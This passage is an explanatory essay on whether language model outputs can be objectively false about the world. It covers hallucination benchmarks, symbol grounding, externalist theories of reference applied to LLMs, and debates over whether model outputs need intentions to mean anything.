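# Can AI systems be objectively wrong about a world they share with people?

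## What does it mean for an AI system's output to answer to the world?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. They are the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which engineers call hallucinations. Philosophers also ask whether the model is then mistaken about the world, or has only departed from what people usually write or from what its developers wanted. The answer depends on what the words are about, on whether anything inside the model is about the same things, and on whether the facts, as well as human approval, can show it wrong.

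### Three standards for one sentence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular language models for the title of the dissertation by Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that it was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. Kalai did write his dissertation at Carnegie Mellon, but he finished it in 2001 and called it "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning".

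So the sentence is false, but it fits the usual pattern of human text rather well. Boosting and online algorithms are real subjects in machine learning, and a student might use "other topics" in the title of a thesis that gathers several papers. The sentence may not occur anywhere in the text GPT-4o learned from, but it resembles a great many sentences that do.

Some theorists nevertheless define hallucination by comparison with text. *Innovation* (2026) uses Kalai and Santosh Vempala's framework, in which a model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. That test counts a true statement as a hallucination if Wikipedia doesn't contain it, but does not count a false statement copied from an article. Kalai and colleagues mention a similar definition as a common alternative to their own, and observe that their results cover it because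 they assume error-free training text. Under that assumption, every factual error is also a departure from the text. But a departure from the text need not be a factual error, and real training text contains many errors.

The third standard is what the developers want. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) lists avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit harm from a model's mistakes. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025), a post that accompanied the research paper, cites the Spec for the view that it is better for a model to indicate uncertainty than to give confident information that may be incorrect. GPT-4o's answer also failed this standard, but a true answer can fail it too. A model that guesses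 a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, and even then its confident answer is the sort that OpenAI says it does not want.

The difference shows up in test scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined to answer the rest. The older model is slightly better if only correct answers count, but the newer one is much better for anyone who, like OpenAI, prefers admitted ignorance to confident error. A developer could also want a false answer. If OpenAI had wanted its model to give the title with "Boosting" in it, that output would have been what OpenAI wanted and still wrong about the dissertation.

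### Reference, content and misrepresentation

Calling the sentence wrong about Kalai assumes that the name "Adam Tauman Kalai" in the output refers to a particular computer scientist. Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it is about. Calling the sentence wrong also assumes that it has content, which is what it represents as being the case, namely that this man finished a dissertation with this title in 2002. The content determines a correctness condition, which is how things must be for the sentence to be right. That condition is not met here. A sentence or state misrepresents a thing when it represents that thing as being other than it is.

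A state can therefore misrepresent Kalai only if it represents Kalai. A scribble that represents nothing can't do so, and neither can a state that represents something else. Language models' states may be of the second kind. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) reports the philosopher Ruyant's conclusion that these systems represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions, not the world. If Ruyant is right, GPT-4o's internal states may have been quite accurate, since a title of that kind was suitable at that point in the text. The sentence the reader saw would still be false, but nothing in the model would have misrepresented Kalai.

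A causal connection with the world also does not settle whether an AI system's output answers to it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate this with an old example from the philosophy of mind. Flies set off a certain neural state in a frog, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog that snaps at a bee has made no error. A theory of content has to allow for a state to occur when it should not, which a list of causes cannot do. Millière and Buckner think this capacity for error distinguishes a representation from a mere causal effect.

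### Objectivity and a shared world

From here on, an error counts as objective if it would still be an error even if the system, its community and its developers all approved of the output. Objectivity in this sense means that seeming right and being right can differ. The facts themselves can depend on people. Dissertation titles, for example, would not exist without people and universities, but once Kalai had submitted his dissertation, later agreement on a different title could not change what he had called it.

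The gap is wider for some sentences than for others. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares three prompts. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a line about Frodo Baggins's return home with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first answer depends on an event on the Moon, the second on what happens in a novel, and the third only on the words of a familiar rhyme. The right continuation of the rhyme would change if everyone began to sing it differently, but people would be wrong if they all began to write that somebody else had walked on the Moon first.

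Shanahan adds that these distinctions don't show up in what the model does, which in all three cases is to generate a likely sequence of words. That is a fair description of the task, but not necessarily of everything that happens inside the model. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer, from the fact that developers train a model to predict text, that predicting text is all it does.

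The idea of a world that AI systems and people share also implies that several parties can identify the same object and disagree about it. Of the other two models in Kalai's test, one from the Chinese company DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama placed it at MIT in 2007. If all three outputs are about one dissertation, they contradict one another, so at most one can be right, and a librarian at Carnegie Mellon can join the dispute and settle it. But if each output is only a plausible continuation of a prompt, the three strings differ without disagreeing. Three people who were each talking about a different Adam Kalai would not be disagreeing either.

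### Four questions

Much of the dispute over whether language models "really" get things wrong comes from running together four questions:

1. Does the output have a truth value, that is, is it true or false?
2. Does the model itself represent anything, so that a state of it could misrepresent?
3. Can it grasp that it might be mistaken?
4. Can the facts correct it?

The phrase "answers to the world" has two senses. In one, a sentence answers to the world if the world determines whether it is true. Reynolds uses "answerable" in a causal sense that comes in degrees. An output is answerable to its target to the extent that discrepancies between the two can affect whether the output is produced, accepted, corrected or withdrawn. His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory with a calibrated instrument, logs and later checks can produce it, and so can a language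 model that has learned that such numbers suit such reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but the lead in the sample is much more likely to affect the laboratory's number than the model's.

The question has no single answer even for devices much simpler than language models. If a thermometer shows 21 degrees in a room at 18, the reading is inaccurate, and anyone who records it as the temperature writes something false. It is less clear whether the thermometer itself represents the temperature, since people drew the scale, though Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions might give the states of some artificial systems their function. The thermometer has no grasp of error, but the facts can still correct it in the right surroundings. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that checks the readings against its own standard and raises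 an alert when they drift. If somebody recalibrated the thermometer in response, the true temperature would have changed what it shows. In Reynolds's version, everybody ignores the alerts, so no correction follows.

Suppose a parrot in a shop has learned to call "We're closed", and does so at noon with the door open. Taken as English, the sentence is false, and a customer might turn back. The parrot surely represents some things, such as food and its keeper, but it presumably has no state about opening hours behind those words. Answering yes to the second question for the parrot therefore doesn't mean answering yes for the utterance. Whether the door is open also makes no difference to the call. The keeper could change that by rewarding the call only after closing time, and then the facts would shape what the parrot produced without the bird having any notion of being wrong.

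For a human witness who tells the police that a car was blue, the answer to all four questions would normally be yes. She has said something true or false, she remembers the car, she can add that the light was poor, and other witnesses, records or later events can overturn her report. The last of these is the easiest to lose. If she was alone and the car left no trace, her statement is still true or false and she can still doubt it, but no evidence from the car can now correct her or anyone who relies on her. If she dies after signing the statement, a court may still throw it out because of a photograph, so the record can be corrected even though she can't be.

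Separating these questions makes it easier to see what an author has and has not claimed. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the internal states of some language models can be about things in the world, but they expressly do not claim that such models have any conception of truth or falsity. They therefore answer yes to the second question and leave the third open. Shanahan argues that a model taken by itself has no beliefs, because it has no access to any reality against which to measure its words. He uses a no to the fourth question to support a no to the third and, at least for beliefs, to the second. This step needs a premise, roughly that nothing counts as a belief about the world unless its holder has some way of checking it against the world. The lone witness is not a counterexample, because she can check plenty of other things, and Shanahan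 is concerned with what a system must be able to do before it can have any beliefs at all. But the premise is substantive, and someone who thinks that internal states get their content from their history need not accept it.

### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Harnad gave the second question its classic formulation in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He considered programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols as standing for things. Harnad asked how that meaning could belong to the system itself, rather than depend on the meanings in people's heads, as the meaning of a printed book does.

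Harnad illustrated the difficulty with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone learning Chinese as a second language from this book alone would look up one string of unfamiliar characters and find only more of them. The task is hard but perhaps not hopeless, since people have deciphered ancient scripts. Harnad thought they could do so only because they had a first language and experience of the world to draw on. He thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese from the dictionary as a first language, and he took this to be closer to the position of a purely symbolic program.

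The standard reply was that the symbols get their meaning once somebody connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that working out the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition. He proposed building meaning up from the senses. A system would first form analogue copies of what its sensors receive, then learn which features distinguish a category, such as horses, from everything else, then name that category, and finally combine such names to describe new things. He thought that a sensory copy on its own no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, so merely adding a camera to a chatbot would not satisfy him.

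Language models differ from the programs Harnad had in mind. They are neural networks, which he hoped would be part of the solution, and they process vectors, long lists of numbers whose values reflect how people use words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem still arises, because a model that learns only from text still relates text to more text. Some researchers, notably Bender and Koller in 2020, draw a sceptical conclusion. Bender and Koller illustrate it with a story about an octopus that learns to imitate the messages passing through an undersea cable.

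However strong the problem is, it doesn't affect the first question. A dictionary that defines a whale as a kind of fish contains an error, even though its meaning comes entirely from its readers. Someone who accepts everything Harnad argued, and applies it to GPT-4o, can still call the sentence about the dissertation false, but would deny that the model misrepresented Kalai.

### The stages of a model's life

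The content of a model's states may depend on their history, which begins with pretraining. Developers have a network predict the next piece of text across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next piece more probable. OpenAI points out that this text has no labels marking its statements as true or false. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions.

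Success at this stage does not guarantee truth. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice its error rate when sorting candidate statements into valid and invalid, minus two correction terms. These terms are small when false candidates far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Models sort badly when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

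Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good responses, and usually on human rankings of its outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They may also use verifiable rewards, which are signals from an automatic check, such as a test that runs the model's code. Pretraining and post-training correspond only loosely to the standards of human text and developers' wishes, respectively, because facts about the world can influence both. Many people who wrote the training text had looked at the things they described, and a rater may prefer an answer because she has checked that it is true.

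In deployment, a model's weights are normally fixed, and people seldom use the model alone. Reynolds uses "arrangement" to mean the model together with the prompts, records, tools, sensors and reviewers active for a given task. He distinguishes derivative answerability, the constraint an arrangement inherits from past corrections, from live answerability, any current route by which a new discrepancy can reach it. None of the three models in Kalai's test searched the web, so GPT-4o had only whatever trace of the dissertation its training had left in the weights. If the same weights were connected to Carnegie Mellon's library catalogue, they would belong to a different arrangement, which might well have got the title right.

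## Can words learned only from text refer to things?

GPT-4o's sentence about the dissertation is false about Adam Kalai only if the name in it refers to him. The model learned such names from other people's writing, and Harnad's dictionary example makes it hard to see how writing alone could connect a name with a man. Bender and Koller, the computational linguists behind the octopus story, argued that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what words mean. The main reply comes from philosophers of language, who hold that a speaker needs very little to refer to something.

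### The octopus

Suppose that the octopus, which is highly intelligent, comes to imitate perfectly the way people on land use the word "coconut" in their messages. Bender and Koller think it still would not know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect utterances containing the word with coconuts. The argument, which the philosopher Steffen Koch summarises in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

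1. A system that learns only from text has access only to the forms of words, that is, to which strings occur and which others occur near them.
2. Nobody knows what a word means without being able to connect utterances containing it with the world.
3. Information about forms does not supply that ability, however much of it there is.
4. So a system that learns only from text does not learn what words mean.

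In another sense, the octopus would presumably know a good deal about coconuts. It could work out from the messages, for example, that a coconut is a fruit. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to each other, from referential semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. He suspects that even people who describe language models as purely syntactic would, if pressed, grant them inferential semantics. If so, the main dispute is about reference.

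Bender and Koller's conclusion is about what the system learns. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, observe that the octopus paper did not directly consider whether such a system could still produce meaningful language. To conclude from the octopus argument that a model's words refer to nothing, we must also assume that a word refers only if whoever produces it knows what it means. That assumption seems to be false of people, though it sounds plausible.

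### Kripke's chains and Putnam's Twin Earth

A theory that the philosopher Saul Kripke attributed to Frege and Russell would support the added premise. On this theory, a speaker associates a name with a description, and the name refers to whatever fits that description. To refer to a thing, a speaker must therefore know enough to tell it apart from other things. Koch points out that the octopus test requires this too.

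Kripke attacked the description theory in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), and Mandelkern and Linzen adapt one of his cases. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He has said something false about Peano. But the only substantial description he could offer fits Gödel, so on the description theory he would have referred to Gödel and said something true.

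Giving Luke a different description, such as "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano", leaves the theory open to similar counterexamples. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Kripke, ask us to suppose that contemporaries called both men "Georg Kreisel" and that later writers gave them the names we know. Luke would still be talking about Peano, even though the description wouldn't fit him. Philosophers are still devising descriptions to escape such cases, but the cases have persuaded many of them to give up the theory.

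In Kripke's own picture, a name begins with something like a baptism. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name passes from one person to the next. A man who has picked up the name "Feynman" can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if he couldn't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, because the chain of speakers who passed it to him goes back to Feynman. Kripke added that whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark doesn't continue the old chain.

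Hilary Putnam made a similar case for general terms in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is not H₂O but a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people had used the word for. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has still said something false.

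Both accounts are externalist, meaning that they make reference depend partly on things a speaker need not know. They also explain how a whole community can be wrong. If everyone came to believe Luke's sentence and nothing else of substance about Peano, the description theory would make the sentence true. On Kripke's account, it would be false even though everyone believed it, because the chain would still lead to a man who proved no such thing. Someone in 1700 who drank a glass of XYZ on Earth and called it "water" would likewise have been mistaken, although nobody alive then could have shown that she was.

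### Text with a natural history

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models. They adapt Putnam's example of ants, whose trail through the sand happens to spell the English sentence that Luke sent. The ants haven't said anything about Peano. Luke differs from them because his word has a history that leads back to Peano, and the pattern in the sand doesn't. Knowledge of Peano can't be the difference, since Luke has next to none.

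Now let a language model learn from the article that Luke read and produce the same false sentence. The argument that its word "Peano" refers to Peano has three premises:

- A word refers because a history of use connects it with its referent. Its user needs no experience of the referent, no true beliefs of substance about it and no ability to pick it out.
- The text from which a model learns consists of words that have such histories.
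- By learning from that text, a model continues those histories.

Someone who accepts this can agree with everything Bender and Koller said while rejecting the idea that the producer of a word must know its meaning. A word's history exists whether or not anything in the model can detect it. By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the octopus had no idea what a coconut was.

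Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved the premise about continuing the histories. Their evidence is rather weak: systems such as ChatGPT seem to speak and interact in ordinary ways, and so look more like Luke than like ants. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy imagine a model that learned only from photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled out English, yet wrote as fluently as one that had learned from Wikipedia. They intend this as an objection to the whole approach, and think it fairly obvious that the model's fluency would have no philosophically interesting consequences. An externalist can agree, because the ants' trails have no history of referring to anything, but must then accept that ordinary-looking conversation isn't what makes a system part of a chain of reference.

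In a further thought experiment, Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside is a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages on it, including "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that he refers to Peano. If he does, a lack of sensory contact doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a human who apparently wants to get out, so the case doesn't show that a system without wants or thoughts could do the same.

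### Koch's mechanism and Green's doubts

Koch argues that training itself puts a language model on Kripke's causal chain. He assumes that models have no mental states, so they can't have the intention Kripke required, which is to use a word with the same reference as the person they learned it from. But Koch thinks that intention serves to ensure continuity, since it excludes a man who hears a name and gives it to his aardvark. Developers build language models to pick up words and apply them "in just the same way" as the training texts do, and Koch thinks this design secures the continuity that the intention secures in people.

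A name can also reach a model through conversation. The researchers who asked GPT-4o about Kalai's dissertation put his name in the question. On Koch's account, the name in the answer could have inherited its reference from them even if the training text had never mentioned Kalai, though only for that conversation. Koch also extends the argument to general terms. Kripke thought people could fix the reference of "gold" by pointing at samples. Koch adds social terms such as "money" and "point guard", which apply to anything of the same type as certain examples.

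In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green doubts that models use words in just the same way as the people who wrote the texts they learned from. Models represent words as vectors based on statistics, and people don't appear to learn words that way. Models also can't do everything the writers did. A text might record someone describing the beach ball in front of her as red, but a model without perception can't describe a ball in that way. On Koch's own assumptions, it can't apologise or give a warning either.

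These differences may not weaken Koch's argument much. It requires words to have the same reference, not the same use, and Luke's use of "Peano" also differs a great deal from that of Peano's students. A harder version of the worry is that text from Twin Earth could match ours letter for letter. Since training makes a model's words match the patterns in its text, a model trained on that text could end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on ours, but its "water" would refer to XYZ. So a model's design preserves reference only because the text came from people who were talking about H₂O. Koch can accept this, since a person who intends to speak as others do doesn't thereby learn what they are referring to either.

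Names shared by several people raise another difficulty, because a model may learn from text about all of them. Green's example is "Aristotle", the name of both the ancient philosopher and the shipping magnate Onassis. Often the surrounding words will determine which person is meant. Mandelkern and Linzen add that the vectors of BERT, an older language model, form separate clusters for each sense of an ambiguous word, so one can often tell from the vector whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. But Green allows that in some cases there may be no fact about which person is meant. If a model merged the lives of two men named Adam Kalai, there might be no fact about which of them it had got wrong.

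Green prefers a different argument for the conclusion that models' words refer. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a language, in conformity with its grammar. Someone who can tell a Swahili noun from a verb, but knows no vocabulary, performs a phatic act when she says "Mbwa anabweka". Her words mean that the dog barks, although she doesn't know it. Dust that settled into the same letters would contain no words. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their usual meanings. His conclusion also covers quantifiers and logical words, which Koch's account of names and samples leaves out.

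However, grammar can't be the whole explanation, because Twin Earth's English has the same grammar as ours. A string presumably counts as a sentence of our English because of where its words came from, so Green's argument seems to require a history of use as well.

### Why water and not oxygen?

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's natural history can ground its reference by itself. He starts from the view that "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?", and that a good answer cites something that makes the difference. An externalist can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ by pointing out that H₂O was present in the word's history and XYZ was not. But that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water that anyone ever named or pointed at also contained oxygen.

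An original baptism can't explain why "water" refers to water rather than oxygen, since it would have involved both. Ostertag then considers deference to chemists, who never use "water" for a pure sample of oxygen. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, and even in the laboratory, an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes requires a stricter standard for water than a warm water bath does. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right class of expert uses, and Ostertag finds it hard to see how a theory that leaves out speakers' beliefs and abilities could explain how they do this. Names raise the same difficulty, since a baptism that involved the infant Peano also involved his head, but "Peano" doesn't refer to his head.

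An externalist could concede all this about how words first get their reference and still defend the case for language models. The people who first used "water" had minds, and their thoughts and practices presumably singled out the liquid rather than one of its ingredients. Luke doesn't repeat that work when he learns a word, and perhaps a model needn't either, because it would inherit a word whose reference people had already narrowed down. The externalist would have to give up the claim that causal history alone fixes reference, but could still hold that a newcomer can borrow a reference others have fixed.

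Ostertag would then question whether models can borrow reference, because in Kripke's account each person who picks up a word must intend to keep its reference. He accepts that models could in principle borrow reference if they can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other speakers' usage, but he doubts that either is true.

### An internalist objection

Baggio and Murphy disagree more deeply because they are internalists, who look for the source of meaning in speakers' minds. They first limit which words the externalist argument could cover. A chain may lead from "Peano" to a man, but they think "democracy" and "love" lead only to concepts, not to objects. Words such as "here" and "us" need a speaker who is somewhere and has particular people in mind. Søgaard is more sympathetic but draws a similar boundary. He thinks that chains are a natural way to fix what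 proper names refer to, and that colour words depend more naturally on a model's internal representations.

This limit matters for error because a sentence needs more than a referring name to be true or false. The words "proved" and "incomplete" in Luke's sentence must also have meanings, and a chain that leads back to Peano doesn't supply them. A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen would have to extend their account, as Koch does for some general terms, or combine it with something like Green's.

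Baggio and Murphy at first accept the externalist claim within this narrow class, but they conclude that none of a model's words refer. They argue that people refer, through their intentions and mental models of the world, and that words themselves never do, whoever produces them. On this view, Luke's text and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, and the reader treats them differently because he suspects an intention behind Luke's text. This means that a history of use doesn't ground reference for people or for machines.

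A reader may well be unable to tell the two apart, and Baggio and Murphy ask how we know that a bug in the phone didn't produce Luke's message. But where the message came from doesn't depend on the reader's state of mind. Their account of falsehood is also awkward. They describe Luke's text as false according to our internal models of the world. If that were all that made it false, it would stop being false once everyone's internal model credited Peano with the proof. An internalist can avoid this by saying that minds determine what the sentence is about and the facts then determine whether it is true, but this gives the world outside the head a role again.

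Baggio and Murphy want people to be able to check what machines write. They warn that if "Peano" in a machine-written biography referred to nobody, we couldn't call its claims about him true or false. They propose that output can be about a subject without referring to it. On their view, an AI summary of physics papers is about electrons because the same claims from a person would be. A reader can then compare the summary with the facts, so even on this view it can contain errors about electrons.

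### Circumventing the grounding problem

If models' words get their reference from people, Harnad might fairly say that nobody has answered his question about how meaning could belong to the system itself. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue similarly in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem, rather than solving it, by drawing on content that people have already grounded.

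Their formal framework compares two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On the human route, an idealised person consults reliable writing and interprets it, which yields a set of propositions, P_human. On the model's route, the person writes a prompt and interprets the output, which yields another set, P_AI. The model's answer is sound if P_AI ⊆ P_human, meaning that the person could have drawn everything in it from the writing. Any proposition in P_AI but not in P_human is a hallucination. People also have direct experience of the world, which the framework represents with an extra arrow that the model's route lacks.

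Floridi and colleagues distinguish soundness in this sense from truth, which they define by whether a proposition holds in the actual world. As with the Wikipedia test for hallucination, a model that repeats its sources' mistakes still counts as sound, while one that happens to state a truth missing from them does not. The framework therefore allows for errors that a model shares with its sources.

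The framework traces grounding to the same source as Mandelkern and Linzen do, but it gives the reader a larger role, since the reader turns a string of output into a proposition. For Mandelkern and Linzen, a word can refer even if nobody interprets it, so a false sentence about Peano in a log file that nobody ever opens would already be false. In the framework, that sentence seems to express nothing until somebody reads it.

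### What inherited reference would establish

If the externalists are right, then when a model writes "Warsaw lies on the Oder", "Warsaw" refers to the Polish capital. If the other words also have their usual meanings, the sentence is false, because Warsaw lies on the Vistula. It would still be false if every user and developer approved of it.

That result is about the words. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model itself refers to anything, and so does Koch, who bases his whole argument on the assumption that models have no mental states. Green's speaker can say something false in Swahili about a dog without having a dog in mind. Similarly, a model could produce a falsehood about Warsaw without any internal state that represented the city, and we would need other evidence to show that it had one.

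The chain also provides no way to correct the output against the facts. If Warsaw elected a new mayor tomorrow, "Warsaw" would still refer to Warsaw, and a sentence that named the old mayor as the current one would become false. A model with no search tool and no further training could keep producing that sentence indefinitely. Kripke's man in the market place may know just as little about Feynman, but he can ask somebody who Feynman is.

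## Do a model's words need intentions behind them?

Koch thinks that a language model can borrow reference without the intention that Kripke required, but Ostertag doubts it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go much further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have these. If both premises are true, GPT-4o's sentence about Kalai's dissertation had no meaning, so it couldn't be false.

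### The bat in the window

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the flying animal, but it is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and naturally takes her to mean the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If that judgment is correct, what she said depended on which kind of bat she had in mind, even though her listeners had good reason to understand her differently.

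They find the same dependence in sentences without ambiguous nouns. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130 cm five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with boys his age, but false if she is comparing him with people in general. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either.

Such cases don't show that every sentence needs an intention, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. The conventions of a language narrow the choice, but a speaker still has to pick out one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about the trunk of a car.

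One could reply that a conversation can determine which conventions apply without relying on the speaker's mind. If a British user asks a chatbot where to put her suitcase, her question seems to determine what "boot" means in the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for something like this when they say that a model's use of "tall" is indeterminate unless it piggybacks on the user's prompt. That exception might be large, since nearly everything a chatbot writes responds to somebody.

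### What would count as an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only modest intentions, so a speaker doesn't have to consciously resolve to follow the conventions of English. When Sita says "bat", the word expresses either her concept of the animal or her concept of the equipment, depending on which one figures in the belief that led her to speak. A child can have an implicit intention of this kind without being able to describe it.

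They give several reasons for thinking that a model can't:

- A model receives text as tokens, which are pieces chosen because they occur often, whether or not they are units of meaning. The token for "bat" has the same vector in a text about caves as in one about cricket.
- The same kind of network can process images or proteins, and nothing tells it that its vectors stand for words.
- Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit intention, it is to predict the next one.
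- Models usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, and can therefore give inconsistent answers to the same question.

The first reason is true only of the vector that a model looks up when it reads a token. The model then computes further vectors that depend on the surrounding words, and this is how BERT separates uses of "kiwi" for the fruit from uses for the bird. A cluster of vectors for the fruit may or may not amount to a concept of it, but the single starting vector doesn't rule that out. Networks that learn from proteins and from English also end up with different weights, so their shared design is little evidence of what either has learned. The third reason comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against, and fits pretraining better than RLHF, which rewards answers that people prefer. Engineers can also turn the randomness off. None of this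 shows that a model has implicit intentions, but the second premise is less secure than Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest.

### Deference

Mandelkern and Linzen would say that a model doesn't need its own idea of a bat, because it can defer to ordinary usage. They think that if an intention is needed, it need only be a minimal one, roughly the intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models lack it.

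Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that speakers can refer to things they know almost nothing about, but they think a speaker has to do something to defer to other people's use of a word. When someone learns the name "Peano" from a web page, she acquires a concept that explains her later uses of the name. If she then gave the name to her pet aardvark, she would need a second concept to explain her remarks about the animal. A model that lacks such concepts has no way of deferring to one use of the name rather than the other. An intention to belong to the community would not be enough either, because English speakers use "bat" for both a flying animal and a piece of sports equipment.

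They do allow one case in which a speaker leaves the choice of meaning entirely to someone else. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she can still report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." In her report, "bat" means whatever the first speaker intended. A model that repeats a single source might be in a similar position. But a model's use of "bat" normally reflects many thousands of writers, some of whom meant the animal and some the equipment, and it isn't obvious whose intention would determine the meaning.

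In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a more radical proposal, which removes intentions from the theory of reference. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of the proposal, a system's word can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of the information associated with it in training. They object that the dominant source for "Muhammad" might be the famous boxer, so a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. Koch's version of externalism can avoid this result because a name in the answer can inherit its reference from the user's question. The example therefore counts against making training the only source of reference, but it doesn't show that the chatbot needs an intention.

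### Going Whole Hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) now defend the bolder position that ChatGPT has intentions much as people do. They start from what they call a simple observation, that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". They then argue that answering a question is an action, that actions are evidence of intentions, and that anything with intentions has goals. By further steps of this kind, they conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

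This turns Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument around. Someone who is confident that ChatGPT's answer means something, and agrees that meaning requires intentions, can infer that ChatGPT has intentions. Cappelen and Dever compare this inference to seeing Jones with a knife in his hand over a corpse and concluding that he is the murderer. They don't claim that it is impossible to act without an intention. The inference could be mistaken, but that bare possibility is no reason to give it up.

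A lot therefore depends on the observation. In its defence, Cappelen and Dever argue that people are remarkably good at telling things with minds from things without them. We rarely think that a tree is talking to us, and hundreds of millions of users judge that ChatGPT answers their questions. But people built this record when everything that conversed fluently was human. Cappelen and Dever themselves mention that we may be detecting something that merely goes along with having a mind. If we are detecting fluent conversation, our past success is weak evidence that we can judge a new kind of fluent system correctly, and the number of users adds little if they all rely on the same cue.

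Cappelen and Dever also argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. Most people who wrote the training text were trying to say true things, and training preserved the weights that did well on that text. They think this history can give a network an aim, much as evolution gave the heart the aim of circulating blood. However, pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the text, and a widely repeated falsehood counts as much as a widely repeated truth. The same history seems to be at least as good a reason to think that the network aims to sound like the text. The philosopher Emma Borg, whom they quote, thinks the norm for model outputs is plausibility, so the outputs are meaningful but are not assertions. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also say many false and biased things while still aiming at truth. That is a fair answer to anyone who argues from the number of errors, but it doesn't address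 the objection that pretraining rewards predicting the text whether or not it is true.

### Alien content

If a model does mean something by its words, it may not mean what we would. Cappelen and Dever imagine researchers who want to know why people in a community are dying younger. The researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, traffic data and much else, and it identifies a crucial factor for which no human language has a word. Cappelen and Dever call such content alien. Even familiar words could have alien content. A credit-scoring system could print "Lucie is high risk" and use our words for a category different from ours.

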